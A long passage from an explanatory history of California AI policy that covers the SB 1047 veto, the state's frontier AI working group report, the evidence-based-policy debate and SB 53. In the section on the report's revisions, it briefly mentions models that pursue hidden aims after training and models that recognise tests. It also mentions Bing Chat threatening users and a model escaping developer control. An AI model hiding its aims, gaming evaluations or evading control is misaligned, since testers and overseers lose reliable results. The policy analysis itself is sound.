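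Newsom named none of the scientists who had backed the bill, although one of them, Russell, taught at the same university as Chayes. Li, whom he did name, had openly opposed it. Chayes's view of the bill is less clear, but before the veto, with Newsom and Li on stage, she said that people should build AI as open source and not on a proprietary framework, Courthouse News reported.

*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quotes Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, as saying it was "ironic" to put people in charge of safety guardrails "who have been very outspoken against it". She doubted that anything meaningful would result. Supporters also pointed to Li's start-up. Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people building AI, and that if founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so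 did the leaders of large technology companies, who had the biggest seat at the table. This is a fair answer about her company, but it does not address Olle's complaint, which was about Li's public stand against the bill.

Newsom may also have chosen Li and Chayes simply because he had been working with their universities since his September 2023 executive order on generative AI. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024) describes a summit the state held with Stanford and Berkeley in May 2024. But when he turned to them as advisers that September, he knew that one of them had publicly attacked the bill he was vetoing. In the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), the three co-leads date his request to the announcement on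 the day of the veto.

The press release also defended Newsom's record. His office claimed that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, though it listed 18. Most dealt with particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes, election advertisements, copies of actors' voices and decisions by health insurers. One, SB 896, was closer in subject to SB 1047. It required the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse threats that generative AI posed to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The office had started with energy companies, and Newsom told it to do the same for water suppliers the next year and for communications after that. The state would therefore study some of the disasters on Wiener's list without giving AI developers any new duty to prevent them.

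### Replies to the veto

Wiener answered that the bill "was crafted by some of the leading AI minds on the planet", and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". This was a poor reply to a demand for evidence, because eminent scientists can help draft a bill on a risk that nobody has measured. He had given Lofgren a better answer in August, citing a biologist and the companies' own documents.

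Wiener's complaint about the process was stronger. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "when there was time to make changes to the bill". Late that Friday, Newsom had announced his veto of AB 2286, a bill to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and told its author that his office had offered "multiple rounds of suggested amendments". Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill* covered both vetoes. Newsom did not claim to have offered Wiener any amendments. An offer would not have proved that he wanted to sign, since he had also vetoed an earlier version of the truck bill, but the lack of such a claim makes it harder to believe that a wider threshold would have won him over.

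The companies that had opposed SB 1047 thanked Newsom. Google and OpenAI offered to work with him on other rules, and OpenAI suggested deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Meta told The Verge that the bill would have "broken the state's long tradition of fostering open-source development". Marc Andreessen praised the governor for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", Roll Call reported. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that holding developers responsible for other people's uses was like banning the production of raw materials because somebody might make something dangerous from them. In these replies, the opponents welcomed the veto for reasons Newsom had not given, and none of them asked for tighter rules on small models.

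People also disagreed about who benefited from the veto. Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Accountable Tech, a nonprofit, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". The largest companies gained most directly, because the safety duties would have fallen on them. Small firms and universities gained only if the bill would have stopped the largest companies from publishing models.

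In advice reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Dean Ball, a policy writer who disliked the bill, suggested that its supporters break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency requirements, and work seriously on one of them. He also warned opponents who were celebrating that rules based on use could be far more burdensome than SB 1047. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, he said California already required would-be state contractors to document every use they made of generative AI.

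### Did Newsom mean what he wrote?

Supporters of the bill mostly doubted that Newsom had vetoed it for the reason he gave, that it was not comprehensive enough. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted in a post by Mowshowitz, asked whether a single person in California believed this. Michael Cohen, quoted in the same post, pointed out that Newsom could have called Wiener's office at any time to ask for a broader bill. Mowshowitz thought a more comprehensive bill would have been more likely to be vetoed, and suggested that Newsom had worried about the industry, yielded to lobbying, or acted to further his presidential ambitions. He found one commentator, Ball, who took at least some of the veto message as sincere.

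These critics were right about the small models. Newsom told the Dreamforce audience that the bill might have a chilling effect on developers. Twelve days later, he wrote that it covered too few of them. Both can be true, but a governor who feared a chilling effect is unlikely to have wanted to extend the same duties to every start-up.

Some readers were too quick to take "it's too weak" as Newsom's whole message. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that this did not seem to be his actual reason, because he had also objected to regulating models by size and to applying strict standards to harmless tasks. One of Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources thought he meant that the state should regulate the end application, so that a firm adapting a model for legal work would carry most of the responsibility for it. Astral Codex Ten's author objected, as the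 academics had, that terrorists would ignore such rules.

Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on particular uses of AI and vetoed the one that regulated models before anybody used them. He was already hesitant in May, when a reporter asked him about Wiener's bill and he said lawmakers must balance the calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, according to KQED. So he probably did prefer rules about uses, as his veto message suggests, while his worry about dangerous small models looks more like an argument he found later.

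### Lobbyists, donors and fellow Democrats

Supporters of the bill tended to attribute the veto to industry lobbying. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called it the result of a "tech industry pressure campaign". Meta, OpenAI, and the investors Ron Conway and Garry Tan fought the bill, and opponents hired lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. According to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor.

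The known sums of money are weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California from January to June 2024, but that money covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, and the fight over the bill peaked after June. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, three years before the bill. Those donations show that Newsom had reason to take Conway's calls, but they do not show what Conway asked for or got.

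Accounts of private lobbying are weaker still. Astral Codex Ten's history relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. It says Conway gave $200,000 against the recall, helped organise the technology industry's opposition to it, and "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. Transformer's piece qualifies the same lobbying claim with "reportedly". Conway also opposed the bill publicly, and after the veto he promised to work with Newsom on a safety framework.

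California's budget gave Newsom another reason to listen to tech companies. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* quotes Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, who thought him "quite risk-averse" and unlikely to defy the industry behind the sharpest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Fear of losing that revenue could have led him to veto the bill regardless of donations.

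Newsom's record on other technology bills is mixed. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limited addictive feeds for children, over the opposition of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He had also been angry when NetChoice sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress said there had been "plenty of issues" on which the industry wished Newsom had acted differently. But the two children's laws concerned social media, while on driverless trucks and AI models he protected new industries that he wanted California to lead.

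The events of 2025 fit this explanation but do not confirm it. Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the major AI companies did not publicly oppose Wiener's new bill, SB 53, and that Wiener had consulted both the industry and Newsom's administration. Newsom signed it. This would be expected if lobbying had killed SB 1047, because the companies did not fight SB 53. It would also be expected if Newsom had simply thought SB 1047 too strict, because SB 53 was lighter. In September 2025 he told an audience in New York, without naming a bill, that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025).

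The Democrats in Congress were close to him too. Lofgren sat with Newsom at the party's national convention a few days after she had asked him to veto the bill, Roll Call reported. Pelosi, another ally, praised him less than an hour after the veto. Their requests gave him political cover to reject a bill written by a Democrat and passed by a Democratic legislature. The claim that Pelosi wanted to hold Wiener back for her daughter's sake rests on unnamed insiders and on how observers saw her intervention, and she has denied it.

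Some people explain the veto by Newsom's hopes of becoming president. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, said that for anyone planning a presidential run, the anger of technology donors was "a scary thing". She was describing politicians' incentives and did not claim to know Newsom's reasons. He also had political reasons to sign. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers, including prominent Democrats, asked him to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent in a poll cited by Astral Codex Ten, which used wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on. Ambition explains the veto only if he thought donors would remember it and voters would not. That would have been a reasonable assumption about a technical bill, but nobody has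 shown that he made it.

### Expert disagreement as a reason or a cover

Newsom may have been genuinely unsure which scientists to believe. He sought out their arguments backstage, said the bill had "divided so many folks", and asked for a scientific study when he vetoed it. Li's views could also reach him through people he trusted. According to an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the House members cited her essay prominently, and Pelosi described her as "California's top AI academic and researcher". Someone who relied on Lofgren and Pelosi to summarize expert opinion would have heard more about Li than about Hinton.

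But Newsom gave no sign of having weighed one group of scientists against the other. If expert disagreement had decided the matter, he could have told the Senate that leading researchers were split and explained whose evidence he found more convincing. If he only wanted scientists' support to justify the veto, he could easily have quoted Li or the UC statement, but he didn't. He may have seen that naming Li would lead readers to ask about Hinton and Bengio. By asking for "science" in general, he avoided choosing between them, at least until his press office named Li that afternoon.

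Two of Newsom's other vetoes that weekend suggest that he did not need divided scientists to reject a bill. He vetoed a bill on driverless trucks, pointing out that the Department of Motor Vehicles was already drafting regulations. He also vetoed a bill by Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, that would have made carmakers install a device that warns speeding drivers. He wrote that a state mandate might disrupt a federal agency's study of such devices. He had no dispute among famous researchers to point to in either case. Part of his answer on SB 1047 was similar, as he referred to federal guidance still in progress.

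## What did the governor's expert group conclude?

The expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The group advised the state to require more disclosure from the developers of frontier models, protect whistleblowers and independent testers, and collect reports of harm. It took no position on any bill and did not recommend a duty of care, a shutdown capability or a ban on unsafe releases, which scientists had argued over in 2024. But it thought lawmakers could act before anybody had observed a harm, which put it closer to SB 1047's supporters on what evidence a law needs.

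### Members and method

In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models said it would assess what generative AI can do and how it might develop, focusing on frontier models. Its co-leads, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, planned to review existing research, publish a draft in the first quarter of 2025, invite comments and finish by summer. They kept to that timetable, publishing the draft on 18 March, and CalMatters reported that it was earning praise.

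The group received more than 60 responses through an online form with five questions, at least a quarter each from universities, companies and nonprofit organisations. It summarised them without naming anyone, so readers can trace a request only if the commenter published it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, published its comments as *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Staff of the Institute for Law & AI published theirs as *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), which discusses liability and insurance, among other things. The final report mentions insurance once, in passing, and proposes no liability rule.

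Twenty-three people wrote the report or advised on it, and 24 outside experts reviewed the draft. Several had taken sides in 2024.

| Person | Part in the report | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-lead | Wrote against it in Fortune |
| Joseph Gonzalez | Senior adviser | Signed the veto letter |
| Ion Stoica | Reviewer of the draft | Signed the veto letter |
| Yoshua Bengio | Reviewer of the draft | Signed the professors' letter and the academics' letter |
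| Lawrence Lessig | Reviewer of the draft | Signed the professors' letter and the academics' letter |

Hinton and Russell had no listed role. The bill's prominent opponents helped write the report, while its prominent supporters at most commented on it. However, another senior adviser, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, had written a 2024 paper with Bengio, Hinton and Russell on managing extreme AI risks. The writing group included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, whose work Lofgren and Eshoo had cited against the bill.

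This membership gave supporters reason to expect a report that leaned against them. It also makes the passages that favour them more persuasive, since Li and Gonzalez had no obvious motive to concede too much. However, a senior adviser need not agree with every sentence, and the group said that contributions varied.

### What the group counted as evidence

The first of the group's eight principles is that policy should balance AI's benefits against its "material risks". Few people on either side of the 2024 debate would have objected to that. The second principle is more contentious because it specifies which kinds of evidence lawmakers may use.

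In medicine, evidence-based policy often relies on randomised trials, in which researchers give a treatment to some patients chosen by chance and compare them with the rest. Nobody can run such a trial on an AI catastrophe, and Bommasani and colleagues also thought the science of testing AI models was too immature to support a standard that strict. They therefore accepted historical comparisons, computer modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as evidence. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

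The nuclear example is an easier case than the one the group had to judge. Physicists can calculate a bomb's energy from well-tested theory, while no comparable theory predicts what a larger language model will be able to do. The example shows that predictions can be good evidence, but each prediction about AI still has to be justified.

To assess the risks, the group relied on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written by 96 experts under Bengio's leadership. The report distinguished well-documented harms, such as scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations, from risks with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Nearly everything SB 1047 was meant to prevent fell into the second category. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide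 harm could come within months.

The group recommended looking at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The paper on open models that Lofgren cited in 2024 had done the same. SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information applied a version of this idea.

### The internet, tobacco and oil

The third principle is that early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse. The group's example was the internet, which its designers built for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Officials dealt with individual incidents but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and those weaknesses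 were very hard to remove by the time the internet was a commercial network.

An opponent of SB 1047 could use the same history, because the early design that made the internet insecure also let it grow quickly, as the group acknowledged. The group did not estimate how much stricter security would have slowed that growth.

The group's fourth principle was that policy should give companies reasons to be open about risk. To support it, the group cited industries that had hidden what they knew. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they stressed uncertainty in public and paid for research that would keep the question open. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning on each packet. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with state and territorial attorneys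 general for $200 billion or more over the first 25 years.

Oil companies had similar knowledge. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute described a 25 percent rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

These cases are good evidence for disclosure rules, because in each one the companies held information that would have changed what the public and legislators did, but they are not evidence that AI is as dangerous as smoking. The group had also chosen examples in which the warnings proved right. A study of technologies that people had feared without cause would have been more informative about the drawbacks of regulating too soon, and some commenters asked for cases of failed policy. Others objected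 that AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, already published safety reports. The group answered that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

In the tobacco case, weak federal rules had overridden states that wanted stronger ones. That history was relevant when the report came out because Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. The group wanted states to harmonise their rules but did not accept that they should leave AI regulation to the federal government. In a release, the Governor of California (2025) presented the report as a guide for policymakers across the country.

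The group added three short success stories, about pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. The government estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year, and cars still carry people as well as before. The group admitted that the comparison was limited, because drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling up but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

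### Disclosure, outside testers and whistleblowers

The fifth and sixth principles concern transparency. The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 developers on what they publish. The developers' average scores were 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they did to reduce them, and 15 percent for how people used their models after release. The group wanted more disclosure on these subjects, and on training data, security and testing before release. It preferred publication to confidential reports in many cases, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm.

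Bommasani and colleagues argued that this would cost little because companies already produce much of the information for their own use, but they gave no estimate of the cost. Their argument is plausible for an existing test report or safety policy, but less so for findings that a company has avoided writing down.

Developers also cannot disclose what they do not know, so the group wanted outsiders to test models. Thousands of independent researchers can find problems that a company's own staff would miss, and they do not depend on the company for their income. But many companies forbid this testing in their terms of service. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a crime has to try to get around its safeguards, and the company can then close her account or sue her. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor" to protect such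 researchers, and the group supported the idea. It did not propose a compulsory yearly audit like the one in SB 1047.

The group explained why ordinary whistleblower protection may not be enough. Most existing laws protect employees who report a violation of the law. If a company promises to test every model for weapons knowledge and then releases one untested, it may not have broken any law, so an engineer who reports it might have no protection. The group suggested that legislators consider covering such cases, as well as people other than employees, such as contractors. SB 1047 would have done both.

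### Reports of harm

The seventh principle concerns adverse event reporting, which is common in medicine and aviation. Doctors and patients, for example, report suspected side effects of vaccines, and officials look for patterns. Such a system can detect dangers that nobody thought to test for. It needs rules on which events count, who reports them, what a report contains and who sees it.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed requiring developers to report harms and letting users report them voluntarily. They suggested starting with a short list of harms and extending it as reports came in, since a vague definition would overwhelm officials with trivial complaints. They acknowledged that even compulsory systems miss many events and can be expensive. The federal government expected its own scheme for cyber incidents to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

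SB 1047 would have set developers a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but it had no system for reports from users.

Neither scheme would give warning of a first catastrophe if no smaller accidents came before it. Reporting works best for harms that happen often enough to form a pattern, so the group combined it with testing before release.

### Which companies a law should cover

The eighth principle deals with thresholds, the subject of Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. The group compared four ways to decide which developers a rule should cover.

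| Threshold based on | Example from another field | Advantage | Weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer staff are exempt from some injury records | Spares small firms | Small firms can build very capable models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had |
| The cost of training, such as computing operations | Air pollution permits depend on tons emitted | A company can estimate it before training, and outsiders may be able to check it | Predicts risk poorly, and grows less accurate as methods improve |
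| The model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill | Children's products may contain only so much lead | Measures the danger itself | Nobody knows the score until the model exists, and experts dispute which tests to trust |
| The impact, such as the number of users | The EU puts extra duties on websites with 45 million users | Finds models on which many people depend | The number is known only after release, and developers of open-weight models may never know it |

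A rule that requires a company to protect a model from theft during training cannot depend on test scores or user numbers, because there is no finished model to test or use. Computing power may be the only practical measure for such a rule. The group recommended matching each threshold to the purpose of its rule and giving officials the power to change what a threshold measures as well as its number.

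The group concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, but could use it as "an initial filter" to find developers who deserved closer scrutiny. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size, and the group partly agreed with him. The bill's size test was also partly a filter, but it went further than the group's version because the developers it selected had to pay for protocols and audits even if their assessments found no danger.

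Bommasani and colleagues described the bill's threshold inaccurately, writing that it "used the monetary cost of training" and omitting its second test, the number of operations. In 2024, Li had made a different mistake about the same two tests.

### What changed between March and June

The group revised every main section after receiving comments. It criticised compute thresholds more strongly, discussed the risk that compulsory disclosure might violate the constitutional right to free speech, and extended its discussion of whistleblowers to people who are not employees. It also wrote more about models that companies use internally before release.

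The most important additions to the March draft were about the dangers of AI. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks had grown since then. In April OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group also cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

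The last figure is less alarming than it sounds. The group itself had warned that exam results may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, and a novice who gets good advice about a virus still needs materials and laboratory skill. The companies' own reports are stronger evidence because they concern novices, but each is a company's judgement of its own model, and "cannot rule out" expresses uncertainty.

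The final version also discussed models that behave well in training but pursue other aims later, and models that notice when they are being tested. The group described the current effects as harmless, but a model that recognises a test may make the result look safer than it should. That possibility strengthens the UC signatories' complaint that the tests were unscientific, and makes it riskier to treat a good result as a reason not to regulate.

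### Was this the analysis Newsom had asked for?

Newsom had asked the three co-leads to develop the trajectory analysis that he found missing from SB 1047. If he meant testing successive models in the same way and projecting the results, they did not produce it. The report has no common scale for comparing models over time and no estimate of when one would reach a dangerous level. The group cited growth rates of about fourfold a year for training compute and two and a half times a year for training data. More compute has generally meant more capable models, but these growth rates do not show when a model could help somebody make a weapon.

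The group explained that it could not make a proper projection because testing methods were "nascent and ad hoc" and experts disagreed on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with partial evidence for all three. It recommended rules that would generate better evidence. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an analysis that his own experts could not supply nine months later, and several of the rules they proposed resembled parts of that bill.

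He may still have been right to veto the whole bill. An analyst can favour published safety protocols and whistleblower protection without wanting developers to pay damages for harm that strangers cause with their models. The report gave the bill's supporters little backing on liability or open weights. It described open models as good for research and competition but more prone to misuse, and did not resolve the dispute over them.

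The group sided more clearly with supporters on whether to act under uncertainty. The UC signatories had called the benefits of SB 1047 "hypothetical". Bommasani and colleagues were uncertain whether those who feared the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that if they were, the cost of inaction would be "extremely high". They also warned that the chance to set rules early might not last. The four professors who wrote to Newsom in August 2024 had made much the same argument.

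### The argument over evidence-based policy

The group's position came out of a debate that began before its first draft. In 2024 Bommasani, Li, Stoica and 14 other researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks behind a "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, two of whom had signed the academics' letter, answered them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025). They agreed that evidence was indispensable but thought that too high a standard of evidence would make lawmakers neglect some risks. They placed Newsom's veto message and Lofgren's remark about "little scientific evidence" in the same movement, but cautioned that its members often disagreed.

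Casper and colleagues argued in part that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed the problem after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and most computer science professors have at some time taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues also cited the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, to argue that a good record can lull engineers into ignoring danger. That example supports their case less well than the others, because managers at NASA and at the company that made the booster rockets had evidence of the danger and disregarded it. The company's engineers had warned them against launching in the cold.

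They also printed three anonymous quotations from people who said there was too little evidence to act, and invited readers to guess the sources. One was from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter that Lofgren and her colleagues sent Newsom. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because people who rightly ask for more evidence use the same words as people who are stalling. The only way to tell them apart is to look at how much evidence there is.

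Their most useful contribution was to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how it works. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They thought a lack of evidence could justify delaying substantive rules but was a reason to pass process rules, which produce evidence. They listed 15 process rules, including registers of large models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 1047 contained versions of many of them.

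The same distinction led them to defend compute thresholds. If a rule requires only that companies register large models, a threshold that covers the wrong company just adds some paperwork. They thought this burden "practically negligible" beside the risks. That is true of registration, but not of everything on their list. They also wanted courts to compare developers' safety documents, expecting this to make companies more careful. It could do so only if developers faced consequences for comparing poorly, and those consequences would be much like the liability that SB 1047's opponents feared.

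However, they had a good reason to want compulsory documents. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers because a plaintiff can use the document in court, so liability without a duty to keep records gives a company a reason to remain ignorant of its own risks.

Casper and colleagues also accused five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including Li and Stoica, of failing to disclose ties to companies. In October 2024 the group had added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies. The complaint was fair, like the earlier one about Li's Fortune essay, but it does not show that the argument for evidence was wrong.

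The two sides had moved closer by the time Science published a new version of the article on 31 July 2025. All 17 signed it again, joined by Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, one of the California Report's two lead writers. The article now listed Li's and Stoica's companies and no longer included the sentence about a high evidentiary standard. The 20 signatories warned that people had used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, cited the critique, and mentioned the tobacco and oil companies. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release and protection for outside researchers.

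They still emphasised defences that do not depend on AI law. If a criminal needs biological materials to make a weapon, the state can regulate the vendors, which helps whether or not he has used an AI model. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar argument against SB 1047. The Science article presented such controls as one layer among several, which is a more defensible position.

The 20 also asked policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus and to agree in advance on what they would do if certain evidence appeared. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggested that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, take on the work of building consensus. The conference would bring expertise, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023, so the doubts about industry influence would apply to it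 too.

### When does asking for evidence help?

The answer depends on whether the evidence would arrive without the rule, and on how much harm a mistaken rule would do. For example, suppose a state could restrict the release of certain models for ten years. In this invented case, the restriction brings a net benefit of $2 billion if the models are dangerous and costs $500 million if they are not. The chance that they are dangerous is 20 percent. Restricting them at once then has an expected value of zero, the same as doing nothing, because a 20 percent chance of gaining $2 billion offsets an 80 percent chance of losing $500 million.

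Now suppose the state instead requires companies to report test results for a year, at a cost of $20 million. The results show whether the models are dangerous, and the state restricts them only if they are. It loses a year of the benefit, but the expected value is still $340 million. If companies would have published the same results anyway, the rule wastes $20 million. If they would not have, a legislature that waits for more evidence before requiring reports gives up the whole $340 million.

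The example supports waiting for the results before restricting releases, and it supports the reporting rule only if the evidence would not otherwise appear. In the example, nothing terrible happens during the year. If the danger were a pandemic, it might start in that year, and a legislature might sensibly restrict releases on weaker evidence.

For SB 1047, this means the demand for evidence was strongest as an objection to the provisions that could stop a release or lead to large damages. Better evidence could also have improved the fine-tuning threshold; the Assembly's staff did not know where to set it. The demand was weakest as an objection to incident reports, published protocols and whistleblower protection. Lofgren supported protecting whistleblowers even though she opposed the bill. The veto blocked all of these provisions together.

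Events in early 2025 complicate the case for compulsory reports, because the California Report's new evidence on biological risk came largely from documents that companies published without a California law requiring them to. Casper and colleagues would reply that voluntary disclosure is selective and that outsiders cannot tell what companies leave out. The Science article also cited press reports that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Voluntary publication had supplied some of the evidence Newsom wanted, but a company under pressure to release a model could test less or stop publishing its results at any time.

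## What did SB 53 take from the experts, and what did it drop?

SB 53 follows the California Report's central advice by requiring AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and protect employees who warn about danger. It has no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or ban on unsafe releases, the duties scientists had argued over in 2024. Wiener had left these out by February 2025, before the working group published a draft. In September, to satisfy critics, he also dropped provisions closer to the experts' advice, including independent audits. People who had disagreed about SB 1047 could accept SB 53 mostly because it avoided the issues that had divided them, though the report gave Newsom a reason to sign it.

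### How the bill grew and shrank

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). An early text only declared an intention to create safeguards for frontier models, which might draw on the working group's findings, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex (2025). The February version was "largely a whistleblower protection bill", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), which noted some disappointment that it required no reports or audits. The Senate passed this narrow bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, after no votes against it in committee, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

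The working group published its final report on 17 June, and on 8 July Wiener greatly expanded the bill. The new text required companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and to tell the attorney general about serious incidents.

Wiener then accepted further changes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff explained them in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The changes would require developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030 and disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled. The staff defended the audits much as Bengio had in 2024, writing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. They chose 2030 because the auditing market was still immature. The committee also limited the bill to companies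 with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its proposal for a transparency law.

The audits were still in the bill on 20 August, when the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) summarised it. On 5 September the Assembly amended it again. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the privacy committee that the new text came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders", as recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of its hearing on 11 September. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee's staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The main concessions were:

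- Developers no longer needed independent audits.
- The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covered.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Companies could send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used in-house, where the July text had required them to publish the assessments.

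The duty to disclose a shutdown capability also disappeared. Neither Billen nor the staff said who had asked for which change. The September text did add one duty, requiring companies below the revenue threshold to publish basic information about each new frontier model.

The committee passed the new version by 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

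### Who is covered, and for what

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model would apparently not be covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

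SB 1047 would have imposed all its safety duties on a company with $60 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, the same company would have to publish a short description of the model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

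That last condition leaves a large gap. The July text had covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. Under the final wording, a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage he does. The academics had given Newsom this example in 2024 to show why a law should bind developers. At the September hearing, Wiener still listed models that make it easier to shut down the electric grid among his worries.

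Like SB 1047, the new law excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

### Frameworks, reports and incidents

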